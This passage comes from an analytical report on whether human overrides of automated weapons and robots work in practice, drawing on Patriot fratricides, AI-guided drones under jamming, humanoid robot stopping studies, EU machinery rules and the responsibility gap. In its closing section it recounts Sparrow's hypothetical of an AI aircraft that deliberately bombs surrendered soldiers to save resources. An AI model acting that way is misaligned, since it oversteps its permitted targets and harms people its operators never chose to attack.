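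A more promising method is to copy the West Point experiment and have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. Doing this for every target would lose much of the speed that makes the software attractive. Doing it for one target in 20, chosen at random, would take far less time and would still show how often reviewers and the machine disagree when neither has influenced the other.

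Reviewers must also be free to refuse. An officer who has to justify every refusal but no approvals will learn that approving causes less trouble, and a daily quota of targets would have a similar effect. Useful evidence would include how often superiors overrule refusals and whether reviewers who refuse more than their colleagues get moved to other jobs.

A record of refusals is necessary too, but the overall rate can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each refuses 100:

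| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations refused | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Overall refusal rate | 10% | 10% |

The careful reviewer stops most of the mistakes while rejecting few correct targets. The random one rejects a tenth of each, which is no better than chance. A low refusal rate can also mislead, because it could mean either that the reviewers are careless or that the software is nearly always right.

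To tell these cases apart, an armed force has to find out which recommendations were wrong. It can investigate a random sample of approved and refused targets afterward, using sources the reviewer didn't have. It can also plant wrong recommendations in training exercises. Reviewers are adding judgment of their own if they refuse wrong recommendations much more often than right ones. If they refuse both at about the same rate, their approval is a formality, even when they spend a long time on each target.

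## Can an override be used in time?

An operator can recognize a machine's mistake and still be too late to stop it. To override a machine, a person has to notice that something is happening, understand it, decide to step in, and act, and then the machine has to respond. A cobot's protective stop needs no human action, so engineers can calculate its stopping distance in advance. When a person stops the machine, most of the delay usually comes before they touch the controls.

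Suppose a drone locks onto a truck 600 meters away and flies at it at 30 meters per second. It will hit in 20 seconds, and the truck is really an ambulance. The table takes the 15 and 26 seconds that attentive and interrupted students needed in the ship experiment, divides them among the steps and adds two seconds for the drone. (The division is invented.)

| Step | Operator who was watching | Operator who was busy |
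|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | 3 s | 7 s |
| Understand that the truck is an ambulance | 7 s | 14 s |
| Decide to stop | 4 s | 4 s |
| Press the button | 1 s | 1 s |
| The drone receives the signal and turns away | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 17 s | 28 s |

The first operator succeeds with three seconds left, when the drone is 90 meters from the ambulance. The second operator is eight seconds too late. An alert that cut the time needed to notice the problem to one second, and a display that halved the time needed to understand it, would together reduce the second operator's response time to 15 seconds, whereas a better button would hardly help.

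Air-defense crews may have less time than that. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defense systems, found that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto a shot in automatic mode. The Russian-made Tor-M1 can reportedly go from identifying a target to launching a missile in eight seconds, so a crew that needed 15 seconds to decide would be too late to stop the launch.

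### Patriot's two modes

The Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best-documented case of overrides failing in combat. *Patriot Wars* (2017) is an account of it by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s.

The Patriot's crew approves each shot in semi-automatic mode but can only veto shots in automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

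When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for people to take part in each step. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home very pleased with the system. (Perhaps too pleased. Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the share of Scuds it destroyed below 9 percent, against official claims of 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel.)

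In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this reliance on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley published a version of the paper with two colleagues after the accidents he had warned about. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic mode as trading control to the computer, which raises the question of when a person should take control back.

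### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's screen had shown the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several failures behind that symbol. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a second query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's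 communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighboring unit and had a poor picture of the airspace.

According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so the crew didn't need to stop it from firing. They had about a minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

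A minute should be enough for a 15-second decision, but the crew's training had stressed speed and trust in the system and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The crew also believed that waiting would let a missile hit them. The inquiry found that they had followed the rules for self-defense.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They had units put their launchers on standby, so the Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready.

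On April 2, the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and locked onto a nearby US Navy F-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

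The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure. He noticed the threat, decided and gave an order in time, but the machine did not respond as he expected. Under the improvised safeguard, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, so the safeguard worked only if everyone remembered the combination of settings.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary by US Central Command. Two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet itself for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the center ordered two launches. Hawley himself wrote in earlier reports that the system misclassified the jet. The accounts disagree about whether the radar track was a real aircraft and whether the director meant to fire. Hawley's later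 version is credible because he had read the inquiry documents and interviewed people involved, but it shouldn't count as settled.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't aborted the interceptor in flight, which a Patriot operator can do. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. Before the interceptor arrived, the director would have had to realize that a launcher had fired without his intending it, doubt a track that the system displayed as a missile, and send the abort. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

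### Two in eleven

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people, which is an error rate of 18 percent.

Scharre points out that the error rate looks tiny when measured per sortie. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot batteries, so the system had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. The two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. But the error rate per engagement matters more to an operator deciding whether to override, because it describes the cases in which the system is about to fire. Eleven engagements are too few to measure that rate well. It could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 50 percent, but even 2 percent would justify a quick check when there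 is time for one.

The Tornado case fits Hawley's conclusion that a badly trained crew leaves a system fully automated in practice, since the crew had the authority to refuse but accepted the computer's label. The F-18 case fits less well because the batteries were actually in automatic mode, and better training would have had to teach people how an improvised procedure interacted with that mode.

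Hawley is not sure that training can solve the problem. The general who asked for his investigation described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably under those conditions.

The Army replaced the standby trick. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This gave commanders their second look, and making the system ready no longer meant letting it fire. The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels, but it didn't lengthen the training much. In later tests of software upgrades, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events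 didn't go as expected.

### When jamming cuts the operator off

Even a fast, well-trained operator can't stop a machine that no longer receives the signal. On January 8, 2020, a lost connection contributed to the deaths of 176 people on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. By Iran's account, which Bode and Watts retell, a Tor-M1 operator near Tehran mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get permission to fire, but jamming or heavy radio traffic blocked the request. He had about ten seconds to decide, and he fired. A rule against firing without a reply would have saved the airliner, but it would also have let a real cruise missile through.

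In that case a person still made the decision. In Ukraine, jamming has led engineers to hand the last part of an attack to the drone. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report from June, describes how this terminal guidance usually works. A pilot flies the drone by hand most of the way, then software recognizes the target in the camera picture and steers the final stretch, so losing the radio link no longer ruins the attack. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), longer-range drones may also navigate by themselves when satellite navigation fails, by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images.

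If jamming covers the last kilometer and the drone flies at 25 meters per second, nobody can stop it during the final 40 seconds. The software may follow the right truck perfectly, but if it pulls up beside a bus, the person who chose the truck can't see the bus or call off the attack.

Losing contact matters more when the software also chooses the target. The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target after losing its link, but only one that an operator had already selected. In Operation Spiderweb, an operator who lost contact could no longer correct the software's choice within the target group, although a military airfield contains few civilian objects that could be mistaken for a bomber. Russia's V2U reportedly needs no operator, so if it picks the wrong target, there may be nobody to notice or intervene.

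The disputed Kargu-2 attacks in Libya are hard to place on this scale. Just Security describes the drones as having no data link to an operator, but that doesn't establish who chose the targets. A drone attacking a truck without a link could have found the truck by itself, or it could be finishing an attack on a truck its operator had picked. Investigators would need the drone's settings or a log of the operator's commands to tell which happened.

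### How common these drones are, and how well they hit

By late 2026, AI guidance was routine in at least part of Ukraine's drone force. A defense source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That is about 110 launches a day of a single model. Trench Art reports that AI targeting became widespread in small explosive quadcopters in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

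Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on December 2, and that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. The report does not show how many of the drones over Kyiv used this capability.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, says drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure is easy to misread here because it includes drones that people fly all the way to the target. Many of those now trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fiber-optic drones make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

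The cable is good evidence that jamming doesn't force armies to give up the override. An operator at the other end can, in principle, steer the drone away until the last moment. But a cable wouldn't suit every mission. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometers, and a drone could hardly pull a cable that far.

There is less evidence on accuracy, and it is older. Breaking Defense (2025), drawing on research by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, reported that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remote-controlled ones. Early systems had trouble, though. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes January 2024 footage of a Russian Lancet-3 locking onto an armored vehicle and then veering away at the last minute. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly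 against moving vehicles.

The technology has clearly improved enough for Ukraine to use it by the thousand, but a current hit rate is hard to find. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, says analysts assessed that medium-range drones made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Dividing that figure by the number of Hornet launches would not give a valid hit rate, because the periods and targets differ and analysts see only some of the hits.

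A hit rate also doesn't measure how often the drone hit the wrong thing. Decoys make such errors a problem for the attacker as well as for civilians. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian article from October, discusses dummy targets as a defense against AI guidance now that jamming may be losing its effect. A drone with good terminal guidance can still dive into a plywood launcher, and its operator can correct the choice of target only while the link works.

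### What a drone should do when contact is lost

Designers have four basic choices, and each of them fails in a different way:

| Rule | What the drone does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Makes its warhead safe, if it can, and comes down | A jammer defeats it, and it may fall on someone |
| Return | Flies back toward its own side | It may lack the range, or lead the enemy to its crew |
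| Loiter | Circles and waits for the link | It uses up power and is easier to shoot down |
| Continue | Carries on with the mission | Nobody can stop a mistake |

The right choice depends on what the operator had decided before the link failed. If they had marked a particular launcher and the drone was five seconds away, continuing is much like firing an ordinary missile. If they had marked nothing, continuing means the drone chooses the target, which is a much bigger step. Under Deveraux's reading of US policy, which keeps a weapon strictly within its limits, the drone could continue in the first case, but in the second only if it was authorized to search.

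A single drone can combine the rules. For example, it could continue if it has a confirmed target less than ten seconds away, and otherwise leave the jammed area, circle for two minutes, then return. It would leave first because circling inside the jamming only wastes the battery. A one-way drone near the end of its range can't return at all, so its designers have to choose between letting it continue and giving it a reasonably safe way to crash.

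The operator also has to know which rule is in force. Someone who wrongly believes that the drone will circle when the picture freezes could repeat the tactical director's mistake, waiting for the link to come back while the drone completes its attack.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Stopping a factory robot is usually safe and mainly means lost production. In combat, the threat continues after the machine stops. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* explains that the Patriot and Aegis systems have fully automatic modes for this reason.

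In the Patriot's 11 engagements, an override that blocked every shot would have saved two aircraft and three lives but let nine ballistic missiles through. The Air Force imposed something close to this after a Patriot shot down the F-18, when it barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. Hawley says this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, since ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them.

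He therefore doesn't oppose automatic modes. He thinks a crew facing a mass missile attack can also supervise too closely, by distrusting the system and holding back necessary shots. He advises building trust gradually, through experience of when the system is reliable.

Stopping can also endanger the machine's own side. A driverless supply truck that halts whenever it loses contact could block a road under shellfire, and a drone that aborts over its own troops comes down among them with its explosives. A factory emergency stop would be a poor model for either machine. Both need an override that triggers the safest available action, which for the truck may be driving another 300 meters.

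### What would show that an override works

People who want a human to approve each strike and people who are content with a human veto disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but they could agree on how to measure whether an override works. The obvious measure is the abort rate, the share of wrong engagements that people stop in realistic trials. Armed forces don't seem to publish abort rates for current weapons.

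A trial would have to start when the machine selects a wrong target and end when it stands down, since success at any single step proves little. As in a fair comparison of approval and veto, skeptics would insist that the errors be rare and unannounced. Supporters of automation would insist on counting the correct engagements that people blocked, because a crew that aborted every engagement would stop all the wrong ones but have no defense.

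Bode and Watts argue that operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know the wider situation, and be able to question the machine's choice, as well as having a way to abort. A trial could test these separately by asking a crew what will happen if a launcher comes to ready, cutting the crew's link to headquarters, or feeding the crew a false track. In 2003 the first test would probably have exposed the problem that killed the F-18 pilot, and the second would probably have exposed the Tornado battery's poor picture of the sky.

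The number of trials also matters. If a crew stops all 20 wrong engagements in an exercise, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. That upper limit falls to about 5 percent after 60 successes in a row and about 1 percent after 300. Recording the time of each step would show whether the failures come from people, displays or machines. It would also give control theorists data on how likely an operator is to intervene, which they otherwise have to assume in their models.

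Trials of drone overrides have to include jamming, which can cut the operator's link. Suppose operators stop 90 percent of wrong attacks while they have a link, but the link lasts until the last moment in only 40 percent of attacks. If the drones continue whenever they lose contact, operators will stop about 36 percent of wrong attacks. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 90 percent, so a buyer should ask for both numbers.

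## Do workplace safety limits hold when robots choose their own actions?

A drone's designers have to decide what it should do after it loses contact. Engineers who install cobots rarely face that problem, because an arm brakes and stays in place when it loses power. They also assume that the arm's base won't move and that somebody knows what job it will do. All three assumptions can fail at once with humanoid robots, which walk and need power to stay upright, and some of which run on AI models that work out their own movements.

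### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Machinery standards distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Either one normally leaves a robot arm harmless. But a walking robot needs its motors and software running to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it fall over, as the Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

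In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) put the average humanoid at 163 centimeters and 66 kilograms. If its center of mass is 80 centimeters above the floor, toppling releases roughly 500 joules. The cobot limit for lasting contact with the chest corresponds to about 0.4 joules. A person underneath wouldn't absorb all 500 joules, but limiting the motors' force can't help much because the energy comes from gravity.

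Engineers at Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, added an external safety controller to an early version of Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the robot would fall if communication failed. The engineers later added a category 1 stop and put a separate safety computer on board, which can step in when the main software makes a bad decision.

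A robot that has stopped on two feet is still balancing, so a software crash or sensor failure could make it fall minutes later. Sitting down first would mostly solve this, but it takes time, and someone may be standing where the robot needs to sit.

### Between the button and the halt

Ding and colleagues measured how long it takes to stop a humanoid robot. They had a Unitree G1, a small Chinese model, carry one-inch cubes between two workstations in a 3-by-1.5-meter cell. A light curtain, which uses beams to detect anyone crossing it, guarded the open side. When something broke a beam, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to stop.

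| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| The safety controller reads and processes the signal | 19–50 ms |
| The wireless message travels | 30–39 ms |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| The robot stops walking and stands still | 300–1,000 ms |

The worst case is about 1.1 seconds, and the last row accounts for nearly all of it. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Braking too hard can also tip it over.

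A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 1.76 meters in those 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.64 meters in the 0.4 seconds of the earlier cobot example. The longer distance exceeds the cell's shorter side, even before allowing for the robot walking toward the person.

Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's communications in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, it stopped within 1.3 seconds without falling. That is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22 percent. For comparison, they cite an emergency stop for an ordinary machine, which has a calculated rate of one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours. That stop ends with a pair of switches that cut the power, and engineers know how often such switches fail. The G1 relies on the manufacturer's balancing software for its last step, and nobody has established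 how often that software fails. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the whole system could pass certification today.

Even a stop that keeps the robot upright can cause a collision. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They replayed moments from these runs in simulation and triggered a stop at each one. When they sampled the moments evenly, about 35 percent of the stops ended in a fall or a collision. In a typical failure, the legs stood still but the upper body hit something while moving to the standard stopping pose, because the stopping program had no information about the robot's surroundings.

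Researchers trained a neural network to recognize when stopping a robot would be unsafe. On five new runs by the real robot, it correctly identified 94 percent of the unsafe moments and 70 percent of the safe ones. If 350 of every 1,000 moments were unsafe, it would miss about 21 of them and raise about 195 false alarms. In simulation, the share of unsafe moments it recognized fell from 89 to 75 percent when the floor had more grip.

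Sun and colleagues argue that tuning the network to recognize over 99 percent of unsafe moments would satisfy SIL 2, a widely used industrial safety level. This seems premature, because SIL 2 for machinery depends on the hourly rate of dangerous failures in the whole safety function, including its hardware. A score on simulated moments doesn't measure that rate. Three of the same researchers worked on the later Siemens paper, which says such a monitor can reduce risk but can't by itself support certification.

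### A standard in draft, and barriers until then

ISO is writing a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1. According to the project proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. The project had a working draft by June 2025. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft, which ISO circulates for comment before a later draft goes to a wider vote. No finished standard seems to have appeared by early December.

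The draft of Part 1 covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces closed to the public. It applies only to the robot itself, and a separate Part 2 will cover installing robots for particular jobs. Even a finished Part 1 would therefore leave integrators without dedicated rules for many of the decisions that determine whether someone gets hurt.

China is also writing standards quickly. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to produce at least 100 by 2028. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that regulators approved six national standards this fall. One of the six covers how humanoids perceive their environment, which matters for detecting people but doesn't settle how a walking robot should stop.

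In the meantime, factories and warehouses mostly rely on the oldest method, which is to separate robots from people with physical barriers. Every Digit robot that Agility had deployed before its latest model worked behind barriers, which an interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes as about waist high. A barrier that low has to stand far enough from the robot that the robot can't land across it if it falls.

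In September 2026 Agility unveiled the Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit to avoid a collision. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. An Agility executive said that customers can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs its own walled enclosure.

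Agility calls this "cooperative safety", meaning the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance, so a worker still couldn't steady a part while Digit fastened it. This is much closer to speed and separation monitoring than to the approach used for cobots that may touch people.

### Robots without a programmed path

An ordinary factory robot repeats a programmed path, so an integrator can watch the whole cycle and take measurements at every point where the robot might hit someone. Some newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the brackets in the blue tray" and produce movements many times a second. If somebody moves the tray, the robot takes a different path, so an integrator can't measure every possible path in advance.

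The usual approach is to add a separate safety layer that checks every command, whatever software sent it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes two functions in the revised ISO 10218 that suit this purpose. One monitors the robot's speed, and the other limits where it can move and can adjust those limits as conditions change.

A simple layer stops the robot when a command breaks a limit. A more refined one changes the command as little as possible, for example by enforcing this rule:

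speed toward the person ≤ *γ* × (*d* − *d*_min)

Here *d* is the distance to the person, *d*_min is the closest the robot may come, and *γ* sets how early it slows down. If *γ* is 1 per second and *d*_min is 0.2 meters, the robot may approach at 1 meter per second from 1.2 meters away, but only at 0.1 from 0.3 meters away. If the model asks for 0.5 at that distance, the layer cuts it to 0.1. (This assumes that the person is standing still. Someone walking toward the robot needs a larger margin.)

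The rule works regardless of how the model chose an action, and it is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. But it limits only motion. Suppose a robot clearing a workbench sets an open bottle of solvent beside a heater. The robot moves slowly, touches nobody and stays inside its area, so the safety layer does not stop it, even though the solvent could catch fire. A robot that gently fits a brake part backwards would also pass every check, and the faulty brake might injure someone on the road months later.

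A robot that can pick up anything on the bench may also pick up something sharp, such as a box cutter. In ISO 10218's terms, the robot has then changed its own application without anyone reassessing the risks.

Companies can deal with some of this by restricting the robot's job. They can keep blades and chemicals out of its reach, limit it to instructions from a tested list, or make it ask a person before it handles anything unfamiliar. These restrictions give up some of the flexibility that made the robot attractive, but they restore much of the information the integrator needs.

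The safety layer also has to detect people correctly. Agility Robotics plans to run human detection on an onboard NVIDIA computer. If the detector mistakes a crouching worker for a cart, the layer will apply the rule for carts and may let the robot hit the worker. Agility wants to measure how often such detectors fail and keep checking them after deployment, which is sensible but does not show in advance that they fail rarely enough.

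Limiting speed safely is also harder when a robot has to balance. Slowing a robot arm almost always makes it safer, but slowing a walking robot too sharply can make it fall. A safety layer for humanoids therefore has to limit braking as well as speed, and the two limits will sometimes conflict.

### Who takes over when a robot gets stuck

When a robot drops a part or can't work out what to do, a person often has to help. Digit comes with a handheld control pendant so the customer's staff can intervene on site. Other companies use remote operators, who look through the robot's cameras and either choose its next action or steer it directly.

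How many robots one person can oversee depends heavily on the kind of help the robots need. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company whose robot arms sort parcels, has advertised that one person can look after up to 50 robots. Such an arm stays in place and may only need someone to click on the right parcel. Steering a humanoid around an obstacle takes longer, and public figures on how many humanoids one person can oversee are hard to find.

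Suppose each robot needs two minutes of help every two hours. The fan-out formula gives 60 robots per operator, but that leaves the operator no spare time. With 30 robots, the operator is busy half the time, so roughly half of the robots that get stuck will have to wait. A robot arm can wait all day, but a standing humanoid uses its battery to balance. The Digit 5's battery lasts 90 minutes, so the robot needs a safe way to sit down before the power runs out.

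Delay makes direct steering slower and riskier. In experiments at MIT in the 1960s, William Ferrell found that people working through a delay tend to make a small movement, wait to see the result, then make another. If a task takes 20 such movements, a half-second delay adds at least 10 seconds. If the operator keeps the robot moving at 0.5 meters per second instead of waiting, it travels 25 centimeters during that half-second, and farther while the operator reacts.

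A remote operator therefore can't be the main protection for people near the robot, and the safety layer has to stay on during a takeover. The draft of ISO 25785-1 excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. It seems to cover a humanoid that occasionally needs an operator's help, but not an identical one that an operator steers all day.

### What the injury records show

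On January 25, 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan was giving trouble, and a worker named Robert Williams went to fetch parts himself. A robot struck and killed him (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). He is usually described as the first person killed by an industrial robot.

In a 2023 study, Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the national census of fatal work injuries for keywords related to robots and found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83 percent of the deaths. In 78 percent of cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. The true number may be higher, because a keyword search misses reports that use "machine" instead of "robot".

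Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied serious injuries, using reports that employers must file with OSHA when an accident leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022:

| | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary robots | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations; fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile robots | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

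Those reports leave out states that run their own safety programs, as well as every injury too minor to meet the reporting rule.

Neither study can give an injury rate for cobots, because that would require knowing how many hours people work beside them. Accident reports also often don't make clear whether the robot was in a collaborative application. A cobot that bruises someone every week would never appear in the OSHA data, so the lack of recorded cobot injuries is weak evidence that cobots are safe. It is somewhat better evidence that they rarely maim people, although a few cases could easily go unrecognized.

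Even less safety data exists for humanoids. According to Claims Journal, Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if nobody got hurt, the true rate could be as high as one injury per 22,000 hours, or about one for every 11 years of full-time work. Those hours also come mostly from robots behind barriers, so they aren't evidence of what will happen without barriers.

### What EU law will require from January 2027

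Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. The original date was January 14, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed it. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a package of amendments to EU rules on AI took effect on July 27, 2026. The package changed how the regulation fits with the EU's AI Act, but a Northern Ireland Assembly note on the change still gives January 20 as the start date.

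Under the regulation, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If self-evolving software performs a safety function, the machine must also be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

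The rule about a defined task directly addresses robots that choose their own actions, but its effect depends on how broadly a manufacturer defines the task. If the task is "Move these brackets from the cart to the tray", an assessor knows which objects and paths to expect. A definition such as "Assist workers in the assembly hall" would allow almost anything, including putting a bottle of solvent beside a heater.

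The high-risk list in the EU's machinery regulation includes safety components with self-evolving behavior based on machine learning, and machinery with such safety systems built in (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Manufacturers can't certify these products themselves and must go to an independent body, according to *EU Machinery Regulation* by the testing company Nemko.

This category depends on what performs the safety function, not on how the robot decides to move. A humanoid with learned movements and a conventional safety controller might not need the outside assessment on this ground, while one that relies on a learned detector to avoid people might. The category's scope is less clear if the detector finished learning before the sale and never changes. Nemko treats any AI system that performs a safety function as high-risk, but "self-evolving" could instead mean only systems that keep learning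 in use.

Customers may take on duties too. Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification", which can include a software change, has to assess the risks. If a factory retrains its humanoid for a job the manufacturer never planned, and the new job creates a hazard that calls for new protection, the factory may have to do the safety assessment itself instead of relying on the manufacturer's.

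## Who answers for harm when control is shared?

A retrained humanoid robot may injure someone in a way nobody expected, even after the factory's managers have assessed it carefully. The managers did their job, the manufacturer never planned the movement, and punishing the robot would be pointless. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*.

Matthias argues that we can fairly blame people only if they had control over what happened and knew the relevant facts. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides responsibility. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. This division can fail when a machine keeps learning after its sale, because neither the owner nor the maker chose its new behavior or could predict it.

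His examples include a robot dog that adjusts its walk to save power. It learns that galloping uses less power, and while galloping it runs into a small child. The parents only switched the dog on, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. There is a responsibility gap if nobody had enough control and foresight to be fairly blamed.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) turned this worry into an argument against autonomous weapons. He starts from the premise that someone must be answerable for the killing in a just war. An army that doesn't accept this treats its enemies "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why, and courts can't prosecute war crimes without a defendant.

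Sparrow then imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible in the pilot's place.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, the risk passes to whoever uses it. And if the aircraft really learns and chooses for itself, it will do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those actions to holding parents responsible for what their grown-up children do.

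Armed forces usually prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the damage. Sparrow thinks this works for existing weapons. But a stray shell doesn't choose what it hits. The more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to punish the officer.

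The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Sending it into battle would then be as serious as sending a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it.

So either nobody answers for the massacre, which wrongs the victims, or an officer answers for something they couldn't control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who make their own choices but can't bear full responsibility for them.

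He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem only until the speed of battle and attacks on radio links pushed armies to drop the requirement. Even with that requirement in place, a pilot who fires because software has labeled an aircraft hostile relies on a judgment that someone else made, or that no person made.

### How often is there really a gap?

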